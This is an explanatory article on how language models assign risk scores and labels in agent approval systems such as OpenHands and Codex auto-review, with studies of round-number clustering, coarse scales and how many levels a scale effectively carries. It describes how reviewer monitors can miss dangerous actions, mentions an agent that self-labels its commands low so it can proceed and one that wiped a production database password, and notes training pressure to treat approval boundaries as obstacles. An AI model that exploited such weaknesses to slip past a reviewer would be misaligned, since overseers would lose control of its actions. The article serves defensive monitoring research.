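# How language models use risk scales: clustering, compression, coarse scores and mismatched labels

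## Asking a language model how risky an action is

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. When developers connect one to tools such as a command line or a web browser, it becomes an agent that can carry out tasks. Some of its actions can destroy data or leak secrets, so many systems ask a language model to rate an action's risk before it runs. The rating may be a number, such as one from 0 to 100, or a word such as "low", "medium" or "high". Software then applies a rule to the rating and lets the action run, asks a person, or stops it. An elicited score is any number or label that a model writes in answer to such a request. It depends on both the action and how the model uses the scale.

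Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to free up disk space, and the agent proposes three commands. The first lists the contents of a folder. The second deletes a build folder, which holds files that the computer can regenerate from the source code. The third deletes a production database, which holds a company's live customer records. One model might rate the risk of these commands as 2, 15 and 97 out of 100, and another as 10, 40 and 70. Both models put the commands in the same order, but if the software blocks any command rated 80 or higher, it would let the agent delete the database when using the second model's scores.

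Accidents roughly like this happen. Willison (2025) published a developer's account of giving a coding agent access to production systems on Google Cloud. The agent promptly wiped a production database password and locked the developer's network.

### The scales in use

OpenHands, a toolkit for building coding agents, has four risk labels. LOW is for safe operations with minimal security impact. MEDIUM is for moderate impact, with review recommended, and HIGH is for significant impact, with confirmation required. UNKNOWN means that the system could not determine the risk. The security analyzer assigns the label, and a separate confirmation policy determines whether the action needs the user's confirmation. Under the default policy, actions labeled HIGH or UNKNOWN wait for the user, and the others run. A MEDIUM action therefore runs without the recommended review unless the developer lowers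 the cutoff.

A developer can lower the cutoff to MEDIUM, or to LOW, which makes every rated action wait for the user. In the disk-space example, under the default cutoff, the folder listing would run if rated LOW and the database action would wait if rated HIGH. The build folder action would run whether it was rated LOW or MEDIUM, but with the cutoff at MEDIUM, it would run only if rated LOW.

The OpenHands documentation is inconsistent about which model rates the risk. The user guide describes a separate language model that reviews each action. In the architecture description, the model that proposes an action, such as deleting a database, also rates its risk. The software adds a required risk field to each tool that can change something, the model fills in the field as part of its tool call, and the analyzer reads the label. This method requires no extra model call.

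Developers can also add analyzers that look for fixed patterns of dangerous text without using a model. When several analyzers rate the same action, OpenHands keeps the highest risk level, so a HIGH from a pattern matcher overrides a LOW from the language model.

In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model rates the risk of an action. The main agent works inside a sandbox, which limits which files it may change and whether it may reach the network. Actions within those limits run without a rating, and actions that would cross them need approval. In auto-review mode, the request goes to a reviewer model instead of a person. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, such requests include shell commands that ask for wider permissions, blocked network connections, file edits outside the allowed folders and visits to new websites. The reviewer sees the exact action and a shortened transcript of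 the session, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing facts through read-only checks, though it rarely does.

In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue for using a second model as the reviewer because the main agent's training rewards finishing the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. In their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and only the other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7.

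The reviewer's risk levels are low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* summarizes how they lead to a decision:

| Risk level | What follows |
|---|---|
| Low or medium | The action can proceed when the policy allows it |
| High | The action needs enough authorization from the user, and no rule may forbid it |
| Critical | The reviewer denies the action |

If the review fails, or the reviewer's answer does not fit the required format, the action does not run. In a May account of its own use of Codex, OpenAI (2026) states the approval rule more briefly, saying that the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones with sufficient authorization. After a denial, the main agent receives the reviewer's reasons and an instruction to find a safer path or ask the user. Three denials in a row end the agent's turn.

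OpenAI arrived at these four levels after trying other scales. *codex-protocol 0.63.0*, an older release preserved on docs.rs, contains a three-level label of low, medium and high. The first version of the reviewer, in a code change titled *Add guardian approval MVP*, required both the three-level label and a score from 0 to 100. The code approved an action only if its score was below 80. It didn't use the label, so it would have approved an action rated "high" with a score of 75. If a review crashed or took longer than 90 seconds, the software itself assigned the label "high" and a score of 100, so some of the 100s in such a system's records would not have come from a model.

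*Add Smart Approvals guardian review across core, app-server, and TUI* (charley-oai, 2026), merged into Codex on 13 March 2026, introduced a larger version of the feature and still included the score as an optional part of the output. By 10 April, *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) listed the four labels and no score. A second field now rated the user's authorization as unknown, low, medium or high.

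That second field separates the danger of an action from the user's permission, which the single number had mixed. While the 0–100 score was in use, one revision of the reviewer's instructions told it to mark an action as low or medium risk if the user had approved it after hearing of the concrete danger. A score of 30 could then mean either a harmless command or a destructive one that the user had approved. The same instructions included one anchor description, which is text that says what a case must look like to get a given score. It called for 80 or above when an action would clearly cause major destruction or expose sensitive data. The instructions left the model to decide the difference between, say, 35 and 60.

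Research on ratings by language models uses numbers more often than deployed agents do. Scales of 1–5, 1–10 and 0–100 are all common.

### Three steps in a rating

To rate an action's risk, a language model has to identify the relevant facts, assess how risky they make the action, and report that assessment on the scale it was given.

The facts that determine the risk are often not in the command itself. Cursor, whose coding agent also has a classifier that reviews actions before they run, notes that the same command can be harmless in one workflow and unacceptable in another. A command that deletes a database looks the same whether the database holds test data or customer records. The information about which it holds may be in a configuration file that the agent opened twenty steps earlier. The model then has to judge the risk by weighing what the facts imply, such as how much harm the loss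 would do, whether a backup exists and whether the user asked for the deletion. Finally, it reports that judgment as "high", or 4 out of 5, or 85.

In this third step, a language model writes a score the way it writes any other text, by choosing among likely continuations, and the request doesn't specify how much danger a 60 or a 70 represents. A model may tend to give round numbers, avoid the ends of the scale, or write "medium" where its readers would have written "high". A scale-use artifact is a pattern in the scores that comes from such habits rather than from how the model judges the actions.

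Take a model that gives the deletion of the production database a score of 40, in a system that stops actions at 80. The command runs. At least three different failures could have led to that 40:

- The model missed the line in the configuration file that points to the production server. It took the database for a test copy, and 40 is a reasonable score for deleting a test copy.
- The model knew that the database was live, but assumed that last night's backup would make the loss easy to repair. It underrated the harm.
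- The model had the facts and treated the deletion as the most dangerous action in the session. However, its scores for actions of every kind run from about 5 to 40, so 40 is as high as it goes.

Each failure needs a different fix. The first model needs more context from the session or needs to check the server's address. The second needs better instructions about backups, or may be too weak to judge the risk well. For the third, the developer could lower the threshold or describe the top of the scale more clearly, but more context would not help. Because all three models gave the same score, a log that records only scores would not distinguish these failures.

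A written explanation can help distinguish these failures. The Codex reviewer returns a rationale with its decision, and a rationale that mentions "the test database" points to the first failure. But the model generates the rationale too, and it may not reflect what produced the score. Experiments offer a firmer test, because a researcher can keep the action and the evidence fixed, change only the scale, and see whether the scores change in a way that converting the units cannot explain. If they do, the scale itself affected the scores. Even this does not isolate the third step perfectly, because asking for a number out of 100 may lead a model to assess the case differently than asking for one of three words. The three steps are a way of sorting errors, and a model does not necessarily carry them out one after another.

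Some scales make it easier to see failures at the first step. OpenHands, for example, has an UNKNOWN label that an analyzer can use when it could not determine the risk. A plain 0–100 scale has no such option, so a model without the facts must still write a number, and a guess of 50 looks the same as a considered judgment of 50. Labels have a different problem at the second step, because a word like "high" may refer to the likelihood of harm, its size, or a mixture of the two.

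### Terms for describing scores

A few terms describe what a scale offers and how well the resulting scores work. The example below uses invented scores on a 0–100 scale for four benign actions and two dangerous ones.

| Action | Actual status | Score |
|---|---|---|
| List a folder | Benign | 5 |
| Delete a build folder | Benign | 20 |
| Install a testing library | Benign | 20 |
| Restart a test server | Benign | 40 |
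| Upload a password file to an unknown website | Dangerous | 40 |
| Delete a production database | Dangerous | 90 |

The nominal levels of a scale are the different answers it allows. A whole-number scale from 0 to 100 has 101 nominal levels, and a 1–5 scale has five. The six scores in the table use only four of the 101 levels.

A threshold is the score at or above which the system stops an action or sends it to a person. A threshold of 50 stops only the database deletion, while a threshold of 40 also stops the upload and the server restart.

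The false alarm rate is the share of benign actions that score at or above the threshold. At a threshold of 40, it is one in four, or 25%, because of the server restart. At 50, it is zero.

The detection rate is the share of dangerous actions that score at or above the threshold. It is 100% at a threshold of 40 but falls to 50% at a threshold of 50, because the upload of the password file scores below 50.

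The actions involving the build folder and the testing library tie at 20, which does no harm because both are benign. But the benign restart and the dangerous upload tie at 40, so any threshold that stops the upload also stops the restart.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous action scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with a tie counting as half. The table contains eight pairs of one dangerous and one benign action. The database deletion outscores all four benign actions, and the upload outscores three and ties with one. The AUROC is therefore (4 + 3.5) / 8, or about 0.94. It would be 1 if every dangerous action outscored every benign one, and about 0.5 if the scores were unrelated to danger.

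AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score in the table would leave it at 0.94, but a threshold of 50 would then stop no actions, because the highest score, for the database deletion, would be 45. A model can therefore rank actions well and still fail in a system whose threshold doesn't suit the model's scores. A later section covers how ties and thresholds interact.

Companies that make coding agents publish figures of this kind. Trębacz and colleagues found that the Codex reviewer approved 99.1% of boundary-crossing requests in a sample of real internal traffic that users had themselves approved. If all of those requests were benign, the false alarm rate was 0.9%. That assumption is doubtful, because Trębacz and colleagues also warn that users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences. The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of an overeager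 agent, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's own figures of 0.4% false positives and 17% false negatives for the auto mode of its coding agent, Claude Code. The false negative rate corresponds to a detection rate of 83%.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested on different material, so comparing these numbers does not show which product is better. The numbers also measure the whole process, from assessing the facts to making the decision, so an approval rate does not show why the Codex reviewer approved a dangerous command. The reviewer may have missed a fact, misjudged the harm, chosen "medium" when it should have chosen "high", or given the user's authorization too much weight.

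### Evidence from confidence and quality ratings

Most controlled experiments on how language models use scales have them rate something other than actions. In some, a model answers a question and states its confidence, often as a percentage. In others, it grades an essay or another model's answer. These tasks suit experiments because researchers can check the scores. They can test whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and they can compare a model's essay grades with those of human graders. If a command never ran, there is no similar record for checking its risk score.

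Some of the results probably carry over to risk scores, because the model has to turn a judgment into one of a fixed set of answers whether it is rating an essay or a shell command. If a model favors multiples of 5 both when it states its confidence and when it grades essays, the habit probably comes from how it handles numbers and would appear in risk scores too. A habit found in only one of those tasks is weaker evidence of how the model will score risk.

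Dangerous actions are rare in ordinary use, as the seven denials among 10,000 actions at OpenAI suggest, so most accurate risk scores would be near the bottom of the scale, whereas essay grades usually spread over more of it. A tendency to avoid the lowest scores would therefore affect almost every benign action. Avoiding the highest scores would affect only a few actions, but they are the ones the system exists to catch.

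The instructions also differ. An essay grader may be told only to "rate this from 1 to 10", whereas a reviewer like the one in Codex follows a written policy that describes what counts as high risk. Such descriptions might reduce the artifacts or just move them, for instance by drawing scores toward a number mentioned in the policy. In some designs, the acting model also labels its own commands. A low label lets it continue its task, whereas the score in an essay-grading experiment doesn't affect the grader's own work.

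OpenHands and the current version of Codex both have the model rate risk in words, so a finding about which numbers models prefer on a 0–100 scale provides little direct evidence about how they choose among four labels. The finding is more relevant to systems that use a numerical score, as Codex did in March 2026.

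## Clustering on favored numbers

Scores cluster when they pile up on a few favored values, often multiples of 5 or 10. A model that rates a thousand commands from 0 to 100 might give most of them 5, 10 or 20, and almost none 7 or 13.

Clustered scores may be accurate. Coding agents often list folders and open files, and if a model gives 900 such commands a score of 2, that score may be right for all of them. Clustering is a problem when the cases differ in risk and the model could have told them apart.

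Neighboring scores can help show whether a cluster comes from a habit with numbers. If many commands really deserve about 20, some should deserve 19 or 21, so a large cluster at 20 with almost no scores on either side suggests a habit. It also helps to check whether the commands in the cluster had similar outcomes. Changing the range is a stronger check. A command that deserves 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 deserves about 36 on a scale from 0 to 73. If the model still writes 50, it is favoring the number itself.

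### Confidence ratings from 0 to 100

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) counted which numbers six models wrote when stating their confidence. Each model answered 1,000 four-choice questions from MMLU (a knowledge test covering 57 subjects), 1,319 math problems from GSM8K, and 817 questions from TruthfulQA (which covers common misconceptions). After each answer, the model had to give a whole number from 0 to 100, where 0 meant no confidence and 100 meant absolute certainty.

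| Model | Commonest value | Its share of answers | Share of the three commonest values | Share of multiples of 5 | Distinct values used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 94.2% | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 96.5% | 17 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 88.7% | 28 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 90.1% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 92.1% | 19 |
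| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 95.3% | 15 |

Of the 101 numbers on the scale, 21 are multiples of 5, so an even spread of answers would put about 21% on them. The models used only 15 to 28 distinct values, and even that count overstates how widely they used the scale, because most of those values were rare. The effective levels, covered in a later section, account for this.

Some of the clustering at high scores is probably justified. The models answered between 68% and 81% of the questions correctly, so many answers deserved high confidence. But the questions ranged from easy to hard, and it is unlikely that so few answers deserved a 93 or a 97.

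The favored values also overstated the models' accuracy. When GPT-5.2 reported 95, it was right 89% of the time on MMLU, 85% on GSM8K and 81% on TruthfulQA. When Gemini reported 100, it was right 83%, 79% and 75% of the time on the same datasets. Averaged over the three datasets, the gap between the favored value and accuracy ranged from 10 points for GPT-5.2 to 29 points for Qwen3-30B.

Dai and Wang take this gap as a sign that the model writes its favored value by default, without much self-assessment. The gap alone doesn't show that, because a model that used every number on the scale could be just as overconfident. The differences between the datasets are better evidence, because the same score came with quite different error rates. When GPT-5.2 gave a score of 95, its error rate was 11% on one dataset and 19% on another.

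At least one of the paper's figures for Gemini must be wrong. Gemini's accuracy was 78% overall and 79% when it reported 100, so a reported 100 was almost no help in judging whether an answer was right. The AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones therefore could not be much above 0.6, but Dai and Wang report 0.79. The shares of favored values are simpler counts, and they match what other researchers have found.

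*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that older models such as GPT-3.5 stated their confidence in multiples of 5, mostly between 80% and 100%. Models also round in investment advice. In *One Size Fits None* (2026), between 89% and 100% of the percentages they allocated were multiples of 5. When the models had to search the web first, that proportion fell to 63–69% for the GPT-5.4 family but only to 96% for the older GPT-4o. Investment allocations have no single correct value, so rounding them may do little harm, but the web search result suggests that the amount of rounding depends partly on what a model has just read.

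None of these experiments had models rate the risk of actions, but models favor certain numbers in both confidence ratings and investment shares, so they probably do the same in risk scores. Those scores might cluster at 5, 10 and 20 rather than at 90, 95 and 100, because most commands are harmless.

### Irregular ranges and temperature

Dai and Wang tested whether answers cluster because of the model's judgment or because of the numbers themselves. They kept the questions and wording the same and changed only the ends of the scale. In one version, 3 meant no confidence at all and 38 meant absolute certainty. The table shows the lowest and highest figures among the six models for each range.

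| Range | Multiples of 5 under an even spread | Multiples of 5 in the answers | Answers outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 21% | 88.7–96.5% | 0–0.1% |
| 0–97 | 20% | 85.3–93.8% | 0.4–1.2% |
| 0–73 | 20% | 71.2–82.6% | 1.8–5.8% |
| 7–79 | 19% | 69.8–81.2% | 2.1–6.1% |
| 14–86 | 21% | 68.5–80.1% | 2.4–6.5% |
| 3–38 | 19% | 58.3–68.4% | 8.6–21.2% |

Multiples of 5 became less common on the irregular ranges, but every model still used them at least three times as often as it would if its scores were spread evenly.

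Gemini's answers show the pull of round numbers most clearly. On the 0–100 scale, Gemini reported absolute certainty for 68.4% of the questions. On the 0–73 scale, absolute certainty is 73, which is not a multiple of 5. If Gemini had given equivalent answers on this scale, about 68% of them would have been 73, and at most 32% could have been multiples of 5. In fact 82.4% were multiples of 5, so most of the answers that should have been 73 must have been other numbers, presumably round ones such as 70.

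The change from 100 to 97 is a smaller version of the same test, since it barely alters the width of the scale but removes the number 100. Gemini's share of multiples of 5 fell only from 96.5% to 93.8%, so at most 6.2% of its answers can have been 97, the new score for absolute certainty. On the 0–100 scale, it had given the score for absolute certainty on about two thirds of the questions. It may have switched to 95 or continued to write 100. The last column of the table would not show answers of 100, because Dai and Wang counted an answer as outside the range only if it missed by more than 5% of the scale's width, and 100 is within that tolerance on a 0–97 scale.

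The narrow range from 3 to 38 produced the most invalid answers, up to 21.2% for Qwen3-30B. The tolerance on this range is less than two points, so a 40 counts as invalid. The paper doesn't list the invalid numbers, so it's unclear whether the models overshot to 40 or used the familiar scale and wrote 90. In an agent's risk check, software could treat a 40 as the top of the scale, but a 90 would suggest that the model had ignored the instruction.

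Dai and Wang also measured how efficiently the ratings separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones, scored from 0 (the ratings capture none of the available information) to 1 (they capture all of it). Changing the scale from 0–100 to 0–97 lowered the score by 0.02 for every model, which they interpret as a sign that 100 is an especially strong anchor. The drop is small, however, and they do not publish confidence intervals for it. Scores fell much more on the 3–38 scale, from 0.92 to 0.72 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.62 to 0.40 for Qwen3-30B.

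Dai and Wang's last test of this kind concerned temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. They used temperature 0 for the results above, which means the model always wrote the most probable continuation, and this could exaggerate clustering. Suppose a model gives 95 a probability of 30%, and 93, 94 and 96 a little over 20% each. At temperature 0 it would write 95 every time despite having almost no preference, whereas at temperature 1 it would pick each number as often as its probability implies, so the other three would appear too.

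Raising the temperature reduced the clustering only slightly. On the MMLU questions with the 0–100 scale, the share of GPT-5.2's scores that were multiples of 5 fell from 94.2% at temperature 0 to 91.4% at 0.3 and 88.1% at 1. LLaMA-4-Maverick's share fell from 88.7% to 85.2% and 81.4% at the same temperatures. Only these two models were tested. In both, the gaps between round numbers are already present in the model's probabilities, and the way software picks an answer adds only a little. Raising the temperature to get finer scores will therefore produce noisier scores with nearly the same clustering.

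### Why models favor round numbers

Researchers have offered three main explanations. More than one of them could be true, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Round numbers are frequent in training text | Models favor multiples of 5 in every task that calls for a number, even before any training in following instructions |
| Models copy human rounding | Models round where people round, as in statements of confidence, and don't round where people avoid round numbers |
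| The judgment itself is coarse | A model's probabilities for the possible scores contain no finer distinctions than the scores it writes, and the piles move in proportion when the range changes |

One explanation for the clustering is that models favor numbers that appear often in their training text. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) counted the percentages in a million samples from the Pile, a large public collection of such text. They found peaks at every multiple of 5 and 10, with large spikes at 50%, 95% and 100%. They suggest that the sources include phrases like "100% organic", computer code and the "95% confidence interval" of scientific papers. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model stores each number as a separate entry, with no guarantee that the entry for 10 lies close to those for 9 and 11. A model can therefore learn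 that 95 is common without treating 94 as more likely.

Dai and Wang favor this explanation. In an appendix, they examine the probabilities that two of the models gave to each number just before writing it. On the 0–100 scale, multiples of 5 held 92.4% of the probability for LLaMA-4-Maverick and 94.1% for Qwen3-235B, counting only the most probable candidates. These figures are close to the share of multiples of 5 in the written answers. They confirm the temperature result but don't show which explanation is right. If a model wrote 95, that number would have had a high probability whether the cause was a habit from its training text or a careful assessment.

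One result in the same appendix is slight evidence against a preference for multiples of 5 regardless of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 20, the probability of multiples of 5 fell to 67.3% and 69.8%. Dai and Wang attribute this to a shortage of round numbers on the shorter scale, but 5 of its 21 numbers are multiples of 5, a slightly larger proportion than on the 0–100 scale. A more likely reason is that 90 and 95 out of 100 correspond to 18 and 19 out of 20, which are not multiples of 5. The models seem to have adjusted better to this familiar scale than to one that ends at 73.

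Frequency alone also fails to explain models' choices in a different task. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked models for a random whole number and calculated the exact probability of each possible reply. The study compares base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions of the same models further trained to follow instructions. In the range from 1 to 100, the base models gave multiples of 10 (excluding 100) about 0.92 times their fair share of the probability and other multiples of 5 about 1.10 times theirs. If frequency drove a preference for round numbers, these models should have shown it strongly, since they are closest to the training text. The instruction-trained models avoided round numbers, giving multiples of 10 almost no probability and other multiples of 5 only 0.16 times their fair share. They also almost never chose 1 or 100, although 100 was the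 most common confidence rating from Gemini and Qwen3-30B.

Ansari tested only open models with up to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and picking a random number is different from giving a rating. Still, the result shows that the request affects whether models favor round numbers, because models that always favored them would have done so here too. The frequency explanation could still hold if what counts is how often 95 follows words such as "my confidence is", rather than how often it appears overall. This is reasonable, but it is very close to saying that models copy human rounding, because people wrote those sentences and rounded the numbers in them. The clearest test, which none of these studies ran, would be to train two models on texts that differ only in how often round percentages appear.

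Studies of arithmetic give mixed evidence on whether models favor numbers that are common in text. *Tokenization counts* (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5's mistakes replaced the correct part of a number with a more frequent one. In the larger of its two sets of errors, 56% did, compared with 50% expected by chance. *Benford's Curse* (2025) found a larger effect of frequency. The models it studied had learned a preference for certain digits from their training text, and removing the neurons responsible corrected some of their wrong answers. The title refers to Benford's law, which says that numbers in real-world data start with 1 most often and 9 least often. A bias toward low first digits can't explain why confidence ratings cluster at 90 and 95.

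The idea that models copy human rounding fits the contrast between tasks better. People usually state their confidence in round numbers, but when asked for a random number, they look for one that seems spontaneous. In surveys Ansari cites, 28.4% of people choosing a number from 0 to 9 picked 7, and the instruction-trained models also favored 7 when choosing from 1 to 10. The match is loose, however, because the models' favorite numbers differ from one model to another on longer ranges. The psychological account Ansari uses for comparison also includes a tendency to avoid the ends of a range, but not a tendency to avoid round numbers. Ansari could not check whether the instruction-training data contains these human habits, because the data is not public.

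Copying also doesn't easily explain why Gemini wrote 100 for more than two thirds of its answers. Zhou and colleagues read 100 uses of "100%" in questions and answers from their collection. In 44 of them the writer negated it, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only 3 expressed complete certainty. If Gemini had learned from such writers when to claim certainty, it would rarely do so. It may have learned the number without learning how people qualify it, or later training may have rewarded confident answers.

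Giving people the same irregular ranges would help test whether the models copy human rounding, but none of these studies reports doing so. If people asked to rate their confidence from 3 to 38 also wrote mostly 30 and 35, the models' behavior would look like ordinary human rounding, whereas if people readily wrote 37 and 38, the clustering would be specific to the models.

The third explanation is that the model can distinguish only a few levels of confidence, perhaps sure, fairly sure and unsure, and three or four numbers are enough to express them. If so, the probabilities it assigns to the possible scores should provide no more information than the score it writes.

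Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) provide a good test in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, though their models rated the quality of answers rather than confidence or risk. GPT-4o and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B separately scored the two answers in each pair, and the better answer was already known. The researchers compared the score each model would write with the average of all possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a model gives one answer a 60% chance of scoring 7 and a 40% chance of scoring 8, and gives another a 60% chance of 7 and a 40% chance of 6. Both written scores are 7, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.6.

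On a scale from 1 to 9, GPT-4o's written scores tied in 17% of the pairs. In those pairs, the average picked the better answer 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Llama-3.1-8B's written scores tied in 35% of the pairs, and the average was right in 69% of them. The averages therefore reflected distinctions that the written scores left out. A wider scale did not reliably bring those distinctions into the written scores. On a scale from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's written scores tied slightly more often, in 20% of the pairs, while the averages, rounded to whole numbers, tied in only 3%.

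These two models are from 2024, but the advantage of the average has lasted. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that scoring from the probabilities usually works better than using the single written score. However, when Wang and colleagues had the models explain their reasoning before scoring, the probabilities became much more concentrated on one number, and the average lost most of its advantage. If a reviewer writes a rationale before its score, the probabilities may therefore add little information to the written score.

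Coarse judgment also can't explain why answers cluster on particular numbers. A model that distinguished only three levels of confidence would still need a number for each, and on a 0–97 scale the natural number for the highest level is 97. The results on irregular ranges show that models rarely use the top number this way. Coarseness may therefore explain some of the ties, but not the preference for multiples of 5, which needs one of the other explanations.

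A single neuron can change which number a model favors without making its answer wrong. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-4B to choose a number from 1 to 40. Switching off one neuron raised the share of replies that were 17 from 2% to 77%. Switching off any of a hundred other neurons, chosen at random from those of similar strength, had almost no effect. Huang and Liu leave open how training produced the preference.

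In Jhang (2026), *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, models solving probability problems were much less likely to repeat a percentage from the question as their answer on shorter scales, but their errors grew. Jhang argues that the drop in repeated numbers doesn't show that the models copied less, since the change of scale may have made the original numbers harder to reproduce. Similarly, a lower share of multiples of 5 on an irregular range does not prove that a model is judging its confidence more carefully.

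### Rounding as an honest signal

The use of round numbers can be defended. When a forecaster gives a 65% chance of rain, nobody takes this to rule out 64% or 66%. Linguistic research in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) shows that people treat multiples of 5 as approximate, and use them when they don't know the exact value or don't need it. Rounding 52 to 50 is usually acceptable, but saying 52 when the value is 50 can mislead. By this reasoning, rating a command 60 is more honest than rating it 62, because no model can judge risk to the nearest percentage point.

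A test that Dai and Wang ran before their main experiment supports this view. When they didn't require a whole number, about 8% of the responses gave something else, such as a decimal or a range like "85–90". So a model that has to write a single number would, at least sometimes, have written a range instead.

The irregular ranges allow a further test of this idea. On a 0–100 scale, rounding to the nearest 5 means using steps of 5% of the scale. On the 3–38 scale, 5% is less than two points, so an equally uncertain model could use steps of two, and only about a fifth of its answers would be multiples of 5. The models' actual shares ranged from 58.3% to 68.4%. These shares are between a third and a half of the way from the models' shares on the 0–100 scale to the one-fifth that the honest explanation predicts.

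Rounding to multiples of 5 leaves only seven usable numbers between 3 and 38, even though round numbers may be a convention and a person might also write 35 on such a scale out of habit. The ratings did become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, although invalid answers and confusion about the unusual scale may have contributed.

Rounding is harder to defend at the ends of the scale. The instruction defined 97, or 73, as absolute certainty, so a model that is certain has an exact number to write. Rounding doesn't excuse the gap in accuracy either. When GPT-5.2 reported 95, it was right about 85% of the time, and it could have reported 85, which is also a multiple of 5.

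Readers can judge how exact an estimate is from its rounding only if the rounding varies. A person who says "about 50" on one occasion and "52" on another has shown which estimate is more exact. GPT-5.2 used a multiple of 5 in 94.2% of its answers. Some of the rounding on a 0–100 scale may well be honest, but with so little variation, a reader can't tell from the number alone whether a 95 reflects a careful assessment or a rough guess.

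*Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) describes training that makes a model's answers less specific when it is less sure. In the paper's example, "probably March 10, 1879" leaves it unclear whether the doubt concerns the day, the month or the year, whereas "1879" shows that the model can support only the year. A risk reviewer with the same ability could rate deleting a build folder as 10–15, and deleting a database it could not identify as 20–95. Because the second range extends past 80, a system that stops actions at 80 could ask a person about the database. A single score of 60 would have let the agent delete it.

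## How many levels a scale really carries

Counting the distinct scores a model gives overstates how finely it uses a scale, because a score it gave once counts as much as one it gave thousands of times.

Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three language models grade 15,406 answers written by other models. On a 0–100 scale, one grader, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, used 37 different numbers, and four of them (85, 75, 45 and 65) made up 70.2% of its scores.

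The count also grows with the number of cases. When Gondara and colleagues looked at random thirds of the answers, DeepSeek's count fell from 37 to about 28 and another grader's, Qwen3.5-9B's, fell from 33 to about 28, so the difference between them disappeared. A developer who compared a week of one model's risk scores with a year of another's could therefore find a difference where none exists.

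The number of different scores a model gives doesn't show how evenly it uses them, even when adjusted for the total number of scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) describes a statistic that subtracts the number of different scores from the total and divides the result by the total. For 1,000 scores with 20 different values, it gives 98% whether the model used the values equally or gave one of them 981 times. The study replaced this statistic with the share of pairs that tied. Its judge, which rated software's attempts to read tables, gave both attempts the same score in 49.1% of pairs of differing attempts on one dataset and 37.5% on another. Even among pairs whose accuracy differed by more than 0.05 on a standard measure, 42.2% and 23.6% tied.

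### Two formulas for effective levels

The effective levels of a set of scores are the number of equally used levels that would produce as many ties. Suppose a model gives a risk score of 5 to half of an agent's actions, 20 to 30% of them and 60 to the other 20%. If someone picks two actions at random, the chance that both have a score of 5 is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The chance is 0.09 for two scores of 20 and 0.04 for two scores of 60, so the chance of a tie is 0.38. The first measure, D2, is the inverse of this chance:

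D2 = 1 / (sum of the squared shares) = 1 / 0.38 ≈ 2.6

If the model had used the three scores equally often, the chance of a tie would have been one in three and D2 would have been 3.

The second measure, D1, uses entropy, which describes how hard it is to predict the next score. To calculate it, multiply each share by its natural logarithm, add up the results and reverse the sign. For shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is about 1.03, and

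D1 = e^entropy = e^1.03 ≈ 2.8

Some papers report entropy in bits, using base-2 logarithms. D1 is then 2 raised to the power of the entropy, and its value is the same.

D2 is never larger than D1, and it gives less weight to rare scores, because squaring a small share makes it tiny. If a model gives 90% of actions a score of 5 and spreads the rest evenly over ten other scores, it uses 11 scores, but D1 is about 1.7 and D2 about 1.2. Clustered scores can be accurate when most cases carry similar risk, so the number of effective levels depends on the mix of cases as well as on the model. A fair comparison between two models or two scales therefore needs the same cases.

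If the mix of cases stays the same, D2 depends much less on the number of cases than a simple count does. In the random thirds that cut DeepSeek's count from 37 to 28, its D2 stayed at 6.98.

### The same answers in five formats

Gondara and colleagues were studying how developers choose training data. A common method is to have a language model grade many example answers, keep the best and train a new model on them. The researchers took 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection, with about four answers to each. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-30B each graded all the answers for helpfulness, correctness, completeness and clarity in five formats:

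- a verdict of "accept" or "reject"
- a rating from 1 to 5
- a score from 0 to 100
- a comparison with one fixed answer to the same prompt, with five possible verdicts from "much better" to "much worse"
- a tournament, in which the model compared every pair of answers to a prompt and each answer's score was its average result

The graders had to reply without reasoning first, and the software always took the most probable reply. The ranges in the table run from the lowest to the highest value among the three graders.

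| Format | Nominal levels | Effective levels (D2) | Chance that two random answers tie | Prompts with a tie for the top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 2 | 1.7–2.0 | 50–58% | 77–78% |
| 1–5 rating | 5 | 3.3–4.2 | 24–30% | 60–66% |
| 0–100 score | 101 | 7.0–9.9 | 10–14% | 40–47% |
| Comparison with a fixed answer | 5 | 2.7–3.9 | 26–37% | 23–67% |
| Tournament | Varies | 13.8–27.7 | 4–7% | 4–10% |

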